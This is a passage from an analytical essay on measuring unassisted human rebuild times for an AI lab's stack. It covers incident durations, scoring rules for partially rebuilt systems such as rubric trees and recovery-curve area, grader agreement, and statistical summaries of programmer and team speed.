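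The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the dates of two of the faults from Anthropic's status page. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which concerns its coding tool, gives the dates of three more, from spring 2026.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Separate bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 days |
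| Default reasoning effort set too low | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Instruction that made answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

These durations include the time before anyone noticed a problem, so they overstate how long engineers spent on repairs. The 34-day case was a deliberate product decision that Anthropic later reversed, which engineers presumably knew how to do from the start. The end dates are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the official incident record, marks the 2025 problems as resolved on 17 September. But FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the last routing fix, on Amazon's Bedrock service, to 18 September. If that fix is taken as the end date, the routing fault lasted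 44 days instead of 30.

The deleted-reasoning bug is the most useful case for estimating human repair times. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, presumably with Claude's help. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code changes and the related code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. The models had an easier task than the engineers, because someone had already worked out which changes to check.

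### AI agents in incident response

AI agents already do much of the early work on some incidents. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude responding first when the systems that automatically test and release the company's code fail. Claude searches logs and recent changes, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In the fastest cases, it identifies the cause in its first report, within 4 minutes. Claude often also proposes the fix, which an engineer reviews, merges and releases. The engineer who built the system recalls that a late-night problem used to take about an hour to investigate and fix.

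Palcuie, one of Anthropic's reliability engineers, was more cautious about the service that runs Claude. In his 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he asked whether Claude fixes the company's incidents and answered "no", though he called it superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a burst of server errors, and it traced them to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported an ordinary bug.

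Claude did worse at working out causes. The servers that run Claude keep intermediate results in a cache to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for every new word. When they lose the cache, they must redo that work, and the number of requests appears to jump. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so this weakness may have shrunk.

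According to Google's *AI in SRE*, Google also uses AI agents to handle alerts, and they can resolve or mitigate many problems on their own. This probably leaves engineers with far fewer alerts to review. Both companies sell AI agents, so they have an interest in describing them favourably. Neither account compares repair times with and without AI on similar incidents.

But some unassisted repairs must already happen. According to his speaker biography, Palcuie has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. Records of those outages would be valuable, as long as the engineers didn't use another company's model instead. A lab could record whether each incident was repaired by conventional automation, people with AI help, or people without it. Suppose a lab did this for two years and had 100 incidents each year.

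| Repaired by | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 80 incidents, 5 minutes each | 90 incidents, 5 minutes each |
| People with AI | 15 incidents, 2 hours each | 9 incidents, 1 hour each |
| People without AI | 5 incidents, 10 hours each | 1 incident, 30 hours |
| **MTTR** | **52 minutes** | **28 minutes** |

The lab's MTTR falls by almost half while the unassisted repair time triples. A short MTTR may therefore mostly measure the automation. The 30-hour repair doesn't prove that the engineers got worse, because automation and AI may have fixed the easier faults and left them a harder one. A rebuild drill can avoid this problem by giving people a fault of known difficulty.

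## How should a partly rebuilt system be scored?

A team in a rebuild drill may run out of time with most of a stack working. The lab then has to decide how much credit to give, and sensible scoring rules can rank the same two teams differently. As an example, two hypothetical teams have 30 working days to rebuild the example stack. The lab has weighted each component by importance, and the weights add up to 1.

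| Component | Weight | Team A passes | Team B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.2 | Day 6 | Day 4 |
| Training code | 0.3 | Day 20 | Day 12 |
| Post-training | 0.2 | Day 30 | Never |
| Evaluation | 0.1 | Day 8 | Day 5 |
| Serving | 0.2 | Day 12 | Day 8 |

Team A's complete system also passes its acceptance test on day 30, so its time to reconstitute is 30 days. Team B was faster at everything it finished, but it never got post-training to work. Its newly trained model therefore can't reliably follow instructions, and most customers would have little use for it.

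### Four scoring rules

The simplest rule is all or nothing:

S = 1 if the whole system passes its acceptance test by the deadline, otherwise 0

Team A scores 1 and Team B scores 0. This rule rewards finishing, which is what a lab wants in a real emergency, but it ignores partial progress. A team that was one day short gets the same score as a team that achieved nothing, and a team that realises on day 20 that it can't finish can't raise its score by carrying on.

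*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pass rate can leave out large differences in partial success. The researchers asked four AI agents to reproduce results from machine learning papers and scored each attempt from 0 to 10. On papers that required retraining a model, the agents fully reproduced the result in 15% to 27% of attempts, and got at least a partial result (a score of 6 or more) in 27% to 70%. Teams of people might also have similar completion rates but do very different amounts of useful work.

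A weighted sum gives credit for that work:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i, and xᵢ is how much of it the team has rebuilt by the deadline, from 0 to 1. If a component counts only when it passes, Team A scores 1.0 and Team B scores 0.8. Under this rule, a team does best by passing components with as much total weight as it can before the deadline, which may mean abandoning the hardest one. The serving component adds the same amount to the score whether it passes on day 8 or day 29.

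The third rule limits the score by the weakest essential component:

S = the smaller of Σ wᵢxᵢ and the lowest xᵢ among the essential components

If post-training is essential, Team B scores 0 again. If the lab treats evaluation as useful but not essential, a team that lacks only evaluation scores 0.9. This rule encourages a team to work on the essential part that is furthest behind, since improving the others won't raise its score.

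Disaster engineers have used similar limits, according to *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications. Some set the score to zero when performance falls below a critical level. Others multiply several measures together, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Multiplying is harsher than taking the lowest value. Five components that are each 90% complete have a lowest value of 0.90 but a product of 0.59.

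The fourth rule uses the recovery curve, which plots the share of function restored, Q(t), against time. The score is the area under the curve divided by the length of the drill, T:

S = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Q(t) dt

Team A scores 0.45 and Team B scores 0.58. This rule rewards restoring things early, especially heavily weighted things that don't take long.

| Rule | Team A | Team B | What raises the score |
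|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | Finishing the whole system |
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | Passing more weight by the deadline |
| Weakest essential component | 1.0 | 0 | Improving the part that is furthest behind |
| Area under the curve | 0.45 | 0.58 | Passing components sooner |

Only the area ranks Team B ahead, even though Team B has no complete system. The area contains information that the other rules lack, but this ranking looks backwards, so the lab needs to know what produced the score before deciding what to do with it.

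### Partial credit in PaperBench

A weighted sum of five pass-or-fail components is very coarse. It gives Team B the same total whether the team wrote good post-training code that fell slightly short of the required score or wrote none. A rubric tree separates these cases by breaking each component into smaller items that a grader can check.

The best-known example in AI research is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. Each paper has a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions, and the branches below divide this into more and more specific outcomes, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these final items, called leaves.

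A leaf scores 1 if the work meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the same calculation continues up to the top. Suppose a lab gives post-training three leaves: the code is correct (weight 1), the code runs to completion (weight 1), and the resulting model is good enough (weight 2). If Team B achieves the first two, its score for post-training is

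(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5

Post-training has a weight of 0.2 in the whole stack, so this raises Team B's weighted sum from 0.8 to 0.9. Under the weakest-component rule, Team B's score rises from 0 to 0.5.

Because the weights apply at each level, adding leaves to a branch doesn't increase that branch's share of the score. In one PaperBench tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check whether particular experiments ran. If every leaf counted equally, those checks would make up 92% of the score.

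The leaves in PaperBench come in three types, like those in the post-training example. Code development items check whether the code looks correct, execution items check whether it ran, and result items check whether the output matches the paper. Starace and colleagues point out that the result items would be enough to define a successful replication, but they added the other two types so that a replication could earn credit before it produced the right results.

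The human scores show how generous this can be. The researchers recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, matched them to the papers they felt most confident about, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with enough data, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

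Replication attempts that scored 41.4% overall scored 72.4% on code development, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results. Most of the credit was for code that looked right but had not yet produced the original findings. A lab that saw only the overall score could badly underestimate how much work remained.

PaperBench's 48 hours can't be used as an unassisted rebuild time either. Participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and the figure includes both their working time and the hours their computers spent running experiments overnight. Still, starting from a paper without its code is a fairly good model of a lab that has lost its files, and few other studies have tracked skilled people doing this kind of work for so long.

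A rebuild drill should also copy each rebuilt component to a new machine and run it from the beginning, as PaperBench did with each submission before grading. A component that worked only because of something its builder had installed by hand would fail there. The test would also show whether anyone outside the team could start the component.

### Whether graders agree

A finely divided rubric is useful only if different graders give similar scores. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication, so they used an AI model as the judge. They compared its verdicts with human ones using F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both wrongly awarded and wrongly withheld passes and has a maximum of 1. Their chosen judge scored 0.83 overall and 0.94 on result items. Its lowest score, 0.72, was on code development, where the human participants earned most of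 their credit.

Later studies suggest that people also disagree about partial success. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replications in the social and behavioural sciences, three people with research experience graded each of 128 checkpoints. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper calls this moderate. Salunkhe and colleagues' automated auditor agreed with human graders about as well as the PaperBench judge did, with an F1 of 0.82 on whether an agent had reproduced a result. But only one person graded each attempt, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

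Pass-or-fail items help graders agree. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades reports written by AI research agents, compared pass-or-fail grading with a three-level version that allowed partial credit. Agreement between human and AI graders was about 20 percentage points higher with pass-or-fail grading. A lab that wants to give partial credit for a component should therefore divide it into more items rather than ask graders whether each item is half done.

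The lab also has to keep the same rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared AI judges on exam answers and found that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the judges had a rubric. Without a rubric, the judges gave higher marks and agreed less. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) separates two reasons a score might change on regrading. A judge may apply the same rubric differently, or a new rubric may contain a different sample of requirements. If a lab rewrites its rubric every year, it can't tell whether a lower score comes from worse engineers or stricter items.

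Even with a fixed rubric, small differences in scores may mean nothing. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, the scores from four AI judges had an average correlation of 0.90, but two judges scoring the same attempt still differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. A lab with similar graders shouldn't conclude much from a five-point gap between two teams.

All-or-nothing scoring is more fragile when it depends on many separate judgements. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, requires every relevant item to pass and warns that one changed rating can change the final verdict. If a rebuilt system meets all 20 items in a rubric, and a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, the system has an 18% chance of failing overall (1 − 0.99²⁰). With a weighted sum of 20 equal items, one mistake would lower the score by five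 points out of 100. The lab should therefore use a measured test, such as the model's score on hidden questions, to decide whether the whole system passes, and keep human or AI judgement for the partial score.

An AI judge can grade the work after the drill without breaking the rule against AI help. Showing the team its comments during the drill would break the rule, because an explanation of why an item failed often gives the team most of what it needs to fix it.

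### The area under the recovery curve

The area measure comes from disaster engineering. Poulin and Kane trace it to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues on the resilience of communities to earthquakes. If Q(t) is the share of function that a community has at time t, the loss from a disaster is

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

In the simplest case, function drops suddenly and then recovers at a constant rate, so the loss is the area of a triangle. If a water network loses 60% of its function in an earthquake and recovers steadily over 30 days, the loss is ½ × 0.6 × 30 = 9 days of full function. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) interprets this area as the "aggregate harm" from an outage, which engineers try to minimise when they choose what to repair first.

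In a drill that starts with nothing working, Q(t) rises in steps as components pass. Team A's loss is the sum of these rectangles:

| Days | Share restored | Share missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 days |
| 6 to 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 days |
| 8 to 12 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 days |
| 12 to 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 days |
| 20 to 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 days |
| **Total** | | | **16.4 days** |

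There is a quicker way to get the same answer. Each component contributes its weight to the loss for every day that it is missing, so the loss is the sum of each weight multiplied by the day the component passed:

Team A: 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 16.4 days

Team B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.5 days

Dividing by 30 and subtracting from 1 gives the scores of 0.45 and 0.58. The shortcut also shows that the loss is a weighted average of repair times. *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (2023) derives the equivalent result for power cuts, where the area is the number of outages multiplied by the average repair time if all outages count equally. A lab that reports the area is therefore reporting something like an MTTR for components, which can look good even when one essential component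 is never restored.

Team B leads because it passed four components earlier than Team A. For the fifth, the calculation uses 30 days for both teams because the drill ended before it could record any further loss for Team B, so passing a component on the last day scores the same as never passing it.

A longer measurement period would eventually reverse the ranking, even with no change in either team's work. If Team B's stack stayed as it was after day 30, it would lose another 0.2 days of function every day, while Team A would lose nothing more. Their total losses would be equal after 49.5 days, and over 60 days Team A would score 0.73 and Team B 0.69.

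Poulin and Kane found several ways of choosing this period, each with a drawback. Using the average recovery time cuts off the slower recoveries. Using the longest recovery time is impossible if one system never recovers. A very long period makes every system that recovers score close to 1. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) measures from the start of the disruption to complete restoration, which gives Team A 0.45 but leaves Team B without a score.

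Ending the period when each team finishes could also give a slower team a higher score than a faster one. A team that got all five components working together on day 10 would score 0, because nothing worked before then, while Team A would score 0.45 even though it took three times as long. Every team should therefore be scored over the same fixed period. The drill limit is the obvious choice, provided the lab publishes it with the score.

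In PaperBench, the ranking of humans and AI depended on when measurement stopped. OpenAI's o1 model scored higher than the human participants early on, but it improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that the people may have spent their first hours digesting the paper they had to replicate. Engineers who have to relearn AI-written code might also make little measurable progress in the first week, and an early deadline would make them look worse than a team that started writing code immediately.

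### What counts as function

The area also depends on what Q(t) measures. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) drew several recovery curves for the Oroville dam's near collapse in 2017. The results depended on whether the dam's function was defined as storing or releasing water, and on the timescale. The paper concludes that such curves are the wrong model for resilience, partly because they leave out the adaptive actions that saved the dam.

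An AI stack has at least two important functions: answering customers with an existing model and making a new model. If the old weights survived, both teams could answer customers once they had rebuilt serving, on day 12 for Team A and day 8 for Team B. Making a new model also needs data, training and post-training, so Team A could do it from day 30 and Team B couldn't do it at all. A single curve that mixes the two functions can't show that Team B was better at keeping the business running but worse at continuing development, so it would be better to draw a separate curve for each.

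The Oroville criticism is probably too strong for a drill, where the lab chooses the task and a curve doesn't have to capture everything about resilience. It is still a good reason to keep notes on what people did, because if a team passes its test by inventing a simpler training method, the curve will show only the date it passed.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers often choose weights with little justification. Among the studies Poulin and Kane reviewed, one gave electricity twice the weight of water and another gave it nine times as much. Several used equal weights, in one case "for simplicity". Poulin and Kane also found conflicting evidence on how much the choice matters. A study of a gas network reported that weights had little effect on its recommendations. Another study compared the preferences of five groups of stakeholders and found that the value of possible investments varied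 widely.

The weighted sum depends heavily on the weights chosen. Team B's score is 1 minus the weight of post-training, so changing that weight from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the score from 0.8 to 0.95, and changing it to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.5. A company that wanted a good result could give the most weight to the parts its engineers still understood, without falsifying any measurement.

The people being tested, and the managers who answer for them, therefore shouldn't have the final say. In PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each rubric, and an original author of the paper checked it and suggested corrections. This took many tens of hours per paper. A lab could ask the engineers who know the stack to draft the tree, and the people who depend on the stack, such as customers and safety staff, to set the top-level weights. An outside evaluator could approve the weights before the drill.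 If these groups disagree, the lab could publish the score under each set of weights.

However, changing the weights can't fix the area score. Team B beat Team A on four components and tied on the fifth, so its loss is smaller under any weights that give those four some importance. Team B is still ahead, by 0.36 to 0.28, if the weight of post-training is raised to 0.5 and the others are reduced in proportion.

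### Dependencies and the critical path

A weighted sum treats components as independent, but most of them depend on others. Post-training needs a trained model, which needs training code and data. Starace and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their rubrics, where later items in a branch generally depend on earlier ones, but the tree doesn't record exactly which items each one needs. They suggest adding a dependency graph to record those connections.

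With such a map, a lab could delay credit for each component until everything it depends on has passed. Suppose serving counts only when it can serve a newly made model. Team A then gets credit for serving on day 30 instead of day 12, and its area score falls from 0.45 to 0.33. Team B never gets the credit, so its area score falls from 0.58 to 0.44 and its weighted sum at the deadline falls from 0.8 to 0.6. These numbers better reflect how much of the stack was usable, though Team B's area score is still higher than Team A's.

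The same map shows the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to happen one after another. The rebuild can't finish before this chain does. If Team A began each stage when the previous one passed, its chain took 30 days, with 6 for data, 14 for training and 10 for post-training. Serving wasn't on the chain, so passing it on day 6 instead of day 12 would have raised the area score by 0.04 without making the rebuild finish sooner. Spending four fewer days on the training code would have moved the finish to day 26.

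This makes the critical path the best place to look for problems that component targets, like the RTOs in NIST's guide, could miss. Every component might meet its own target while the whole chain takes too long. The critical path can also show where knowledge is missing. Team B had 18 days left after it passed training, and Team A needed only 10 for post-training, so Team B probably lacked something other than time, perhaps someone who understood the post-training code.

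### Parts that work separately but not together

Components can pass their own tests and still fail when the team connects them. For example, a data pipeline splits text into short pieces and gives each piece a number before training. If the group rebuilding the pipeline assigns different numbers from the group rebuilding serving, each group can pass a test that uses its own files, but the finished model will produce nonsense.

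Errors small enough to pass each test can also add up. A team that barely passes the tests for data, training and post-training could end up with a noticeably worse model than any one of those errors would produce alone.

The lab needs an end-to-end test as well as component tests. Using only rebuilt parts, the team would prepare new data with its own pipeline, train and post-train the small model on it, evaluate the result and serve it. The rubric could also have a separate branch for connecting the parts, with an item for each connection. Otherwise a team might leave all of that work until the last few days, since it would earn no partial credit.

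Team A passed post-training and the end-to-end test on the same day, which is optimistic. A real team would probably spend several days debugging the whole system after getting its last component working.

### The temptation to do easy parts first

A team that knows the scoring rule can choose its order of work to suit it. Suppose one group of engineers works on one task at a time, and two tasks have weights w₁ and w₂ and take p₁ and p₂ days. Doing the first task first causes a loss of w₁p₁ + w₂(p₁ + p₂). Doing the second first causes a loss of w₂p₂ + w₁(p₁ + p₂). The first order is better when

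w₁/p₁ > w₂/p₂

A team gets the best area score by starting with the task that has the most weight per day of work, which is often an easy task.

That can be the right choice in a real outage. Repairing a power line that serves 1,000 homes before one that serves 10 reduces the total harm if both repairs take a day. It is worse when the hard task involves waiting, because the team could have done the easy tasks during the wait. Suppose a different team would need 4 days for data, 12 for training, 1 for evaluation and 4 for serving. Post-training would take 3 days of work followed by 5 days of computing, during which the engineers could do other tasks.

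| | Easy parts first | Critical path first |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation passes | Day 1 | Day 20 |
| Serving passes | Day 5 | Day 24 |
| Data pipeline passes | Day 9 | Day 4 |
| Training code passes | Day 21 | Day 16 |
| Post-training passes | Day 29 | Day 24 |
| **Area score over 30 days** | **0.50** | **0.43** |
| **Whole stack rebuilt** | **Day 29** | **Day 24** |

The second plan finishes five days sooner and gets the lower score. A team that used the first plan would also discover any serious training or post-training problem later, with less time to solve it.

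The lab could remove this incentive by making each task's weight proportional to its expected days of work. Every task would then have the same weight per day, so the order of tasks would not affect the area for a team that worked continuously on one task at a time. But unlike the weights in PaperBench, these would not represent importance, and a tedious component that hardly anyone used could dominate the score. The days of work would also be hard to estimate if nobody had recently done the work without AI.

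The lab could also hide the rubric from the team. PaperBench's participants had to work out from the paper what to replicate. In a drill, the team needs to know what the finished system should do, but not how the lab will divide partial credit. Hiding the rubric would make it harder to chase points, although experienced engineers could guess that the training code was worth more than a small test script.

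### Reporting completion beside the partial score

The most dependable approach is to judge teams first by their end-to-end rebuild time and use the partial score to describe their progress. Some recent benchmarks already separate the two. *scBench-Long* bases its official score on whether the final answer passes or fails, and uses rubric scores only to diagnose partial progress.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) does the same. Its results support this approach because they show that many intermediate steps can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. Attempts that reached the right final answer averaged 72.2% on the rubric, while those that failed still averaged 45.8%.

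For the two example teams, the lab's report might look like this:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end time | 30 days | Not finished after 30 days |
| Weight passed by day 30 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Area score over 30 days | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Missing component | None | Post-training |

Team A did better because it rebuilt the system. The other rows show that Team B rebuilt the training code in 12 days, compared with Team A's 20, so it may have useful lessons for Team A. They also show that Team B needs someone who understands post-training. If neither team had finished, the lab would have compared them mainly by their partial scores. When the lab combines results from many teams, it needs statistical methods that handle unfinished times carefully, but for a single drill "not finished after 30 days" is clear enough.

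Poulin and Kane's review cites a warning that single measures of recovery "should be used with care", because very different curves can have the same value. For example, losing half of a system's function for ten days and losing all of it for five both count as five days of lost function. A lab can avoid much of this problem by publishing the day on which each component passed. That takes only five numbers for the example stack, and anyone who disagrees with the lab's weights can then recalculate the score with their own.

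## How should results from very different teams be summarised?

A lab that runs the same rebuild drill with several teams could get very different times, even if every team works hard and follows the rules. Some of the difference will come from ability and some from luck, and a lot may depend on how well each team already knows the system. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's maintainers to deal with the same problems.

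The research came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do by timing people on the same tasks. For this small side experiment, METR took five recent issues (requests for a repair or a change) from one of its own codebases and split one of them in two. It recorded how long the maintainers took and asked contractors to attempt the same issues. Maintainers then graded the results as if reviewing a colleague's work. A score of 0.75 or 1 meant they could accept the work as it was, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first. Four issues have times from both maintainers and contractors.

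| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 9 (second half) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The lowest ratio, 5.7, comes from issue 8, where the contractor's work wasn't yet acceptable, so the true ratio is higher. The other three lie between 14 and 19, but three short repairs are very little evidence for a general rule.

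The extra time varies much less than the ratio. This would make sense if each contractor needed an hour or more to learn the codebase and then worked at a fairly normal speed. Some of them didn't know the tools the maintainers used every day. An extra 80 minutes makes a 5-minute repair take 17 times as long, but an 8-hour repair only 1.2 times as long.

A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues fits this explanation. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of software repairs, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors hadn't spent those hours, and they averaged 32.9 minutes on four repairs from the shortest category, about eight times as long as the 3.9 minutes the researchers assumed for it. On two repairs from a longer category, treated as taking 120 minutes, they averaged 131.6 minutes, about 10% longer.

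A lab therefore shouldn't multiply its own engineers' rebuild time by 5 or 18 to predict how long outsiders would need. Learning a training codebase would take far more than 80 minutes, perhaps weeks, but nobody can work out how many from a ratio based on five-minute repairs. A drill's separate record of relearning time would be a better guide.

### How much programmers differ

People also differ in speed when they are equally new to a task. The best-known ratio is 28 to 1, from an experiment that Grant and Sackman ran in 1966 with 12 professional programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6.

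Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data. Half of the programmers worked at a terminal, while the other half handed in each job and waited two hours for the result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1, and it fell to 9.5 to 1 without the three people who wrote their programs in assembly language. Dickey, in *Programmer Variability*, pointed out that only 8 of the 12 already knew the recommended language, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience with terminals as the other. Differences in tools and familiarity probably explain much of the 28 to 1 gap.

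Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is also a poor way to measure variation, because the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. In one group of Java programmers described in Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the 75th percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th. Prechelt combined data from 61 tasks and 614 people and found that a typical member of the slower half usually took about twice as long as a typical member of the faster half.

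Most of these tasks took minutes or hours, and it isn't clear whether people would differ more on a task that took weeks. Prechelt compared shorter and longer tasks and found no sign that people differed more on the longer ones. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen thinks that complex tasks increase the variation. The longest task in that study, a web project that took 41 hours on average, had some of the largest differences, even though all 16 developers had good reviews from earlier clients and had passed a trial task.

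### Why use a logarithmic scale

Suppose six teams try to rebuild the example stack, and the lab has extended the limit from 30 working days to 90 so that slower teams can finish. Five teams finish, in 18, 24, 30, 45 and 80 days. The sixth stops on day 90 without passing.

The five finishing times have a mean of 39.4 days and a standard deviation of 24.8. A normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with those values would put 6% of rebuild times below zero. Rebuild times can't be negative, but they can be extremely long, so a symmetrical curve doesn't suit them.

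Logarithms suit rebuild times better than raw days do because many causes of delay multiply the time needed. A team that reads code at half the usual speed takes twice as long to read any component, small or large. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so a 20-day team and an 80-day team are equally far from a 40-day team. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean. The geometric mean of 20 and 80 days is 40 days, while the ordinary mean is 50.

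A set of times has a lognormal distribution if their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors produces roughly this distribution. Jørgensen tested six kinds of distribution on data from 21 programming tasks. The lognormal fit best for ten tasks, and a similar lopsided curve with a thinner upper tail fit best for another ten.

Maintainability engineers, who design machines so that people can repair them quickly, have long treated repair times as lognormal. They often specify two numbers, a median and a 90th or 95th percentile. If m is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, then

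90th percentile = m × e^(1.28σ)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

With a median of 40 days and σ = 0.7, the mean is 51 days and the 90th percentile is 98 days. A manager who saw only the median might plan for 40 days, although one rebuild in ten would take more than 98.

Published data on individual programmers give some idea of a realistic σ. One of the highest values comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which estimates how much contractors' times vary on the same task. About 80% of successful attempts took between a third and three times the task's estimated true length. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 75th percentile to the 25th is e^(1.35σ), which allows the studies to be compared on the same scale.

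| Source | People timed | 75th ÷ 25th percentile | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prechelt | Typical of many experiments | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Jørgensen | 494 developers, 10 tasks each | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Third Bit | Java programmers in one experiment | 2.55 | 0.69 |
| METR | Contractors who succeeded | 2.9 | 0.78 |

The examples below assume that σ is 0.7 for teams. If a team's speed were the average of four unrelated people's speeds, σ would be about half as large, because fast and slow members would partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't help a team in which nobody understands post-training. Differences in familiarity would also widen the gaps between teams.

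The lognormal distribution may also underestimate how long the slowest teams take. If the results for Third Bit's Java programmers had followed it exactly, the 90th percentile would have been 2.4 times the median, but it was 3.7 times. A lab that has tested only six teams can't check the shape of the tail, so its estimate of the 90th percentile is partly a guess.

### Teams that don't finish

METR times people to rate how hard its tasks are for AI. Most of the timings in the 2025 paper came from skilled professionals with about five years' experience, working on tasks from two collections, HCAST (mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine learning research). They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%), though an appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%. For the HCAST tasks, METR took the geometric mean of the successful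 times and ignored the failures.

Kwa and colleagues had sensible reasons for counting only successful attempts. Measuring how the chance of success rises with time would have taken many more attempts. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with how hard the task was for AI, because people lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early on a task for one with better expected earnings. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. They expect the bias to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

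A lab that runs rebuild drills has less excuse for ignoring failures, because a drill should detect failures caused by a lack of expertise. Suppose two labs each test many teams with a 30-day limit. The teams' times are lognormal with σ = 0.7 at both labs, but a typical team at the second lab needs twice as long.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| True median | 40 days | 80 days |
| Teams that finish within 30 days | 34% | 8% |
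| Geometric mean of the teams that finish | 19 days | 22 days |

The labs look almost equally good when judged only by the teams that finished. The second lab's typical team is far too slow to finish, so it isn't included in the average.

Leaving out failures also makes people look more alike. In one of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professional developers attempted a hard Java task and 15 produced acceptable work. With the 85 who failed left out, the standard deviation of productivity was 15% of the mean, compared with 41% to 73% on the four easier tasks.

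For the six example teams, the choice of summary changes the answer considerably.

| Summary | Result | What it assumes about the sixth team |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of finishers | 34.2 days | Leaves it out |
| Mean of finishers | 39.4 days | Leaves it out |
| Median of all six | Between 30 and 45 days | It took longer than 45 days |
| Median of a fitted lognormal | 43 days | It would take more than 90 days |
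| Mean restricted to 90 days | 47.8 days | Counts 90 days |

The lab cannot calculate the ordinary mean of all six times because it never observed the sixth team's passing time. The mean would be 49.5 days if that team had passed on day 100, and 199.5 days if it had passed on day 1,000. The median is the same in both cases, so it is a good summary as long as more than half of the teams finish.

Fitting a lognormal distribution also gives a definite answer. The fit uses the values of m and σ that make the results most likely, given the exact times of the five teams that finished and the probability that the sixth would take more than 90 days. The best fit has a median of 43 days and σ = 0.70. This method uses all the evidence, but its answer depends on the assumption that the times follow a lognormal distribution.

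### The Kaplan–Meier curve and the restricted mean

The Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical research, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It estimates S(t), the chance that a team is still working after t days. The curve starts at 1 and drops whenever a team finishes. If n teams are still working just before that moment and d of them finish, S is multiplied by

1 − d/n

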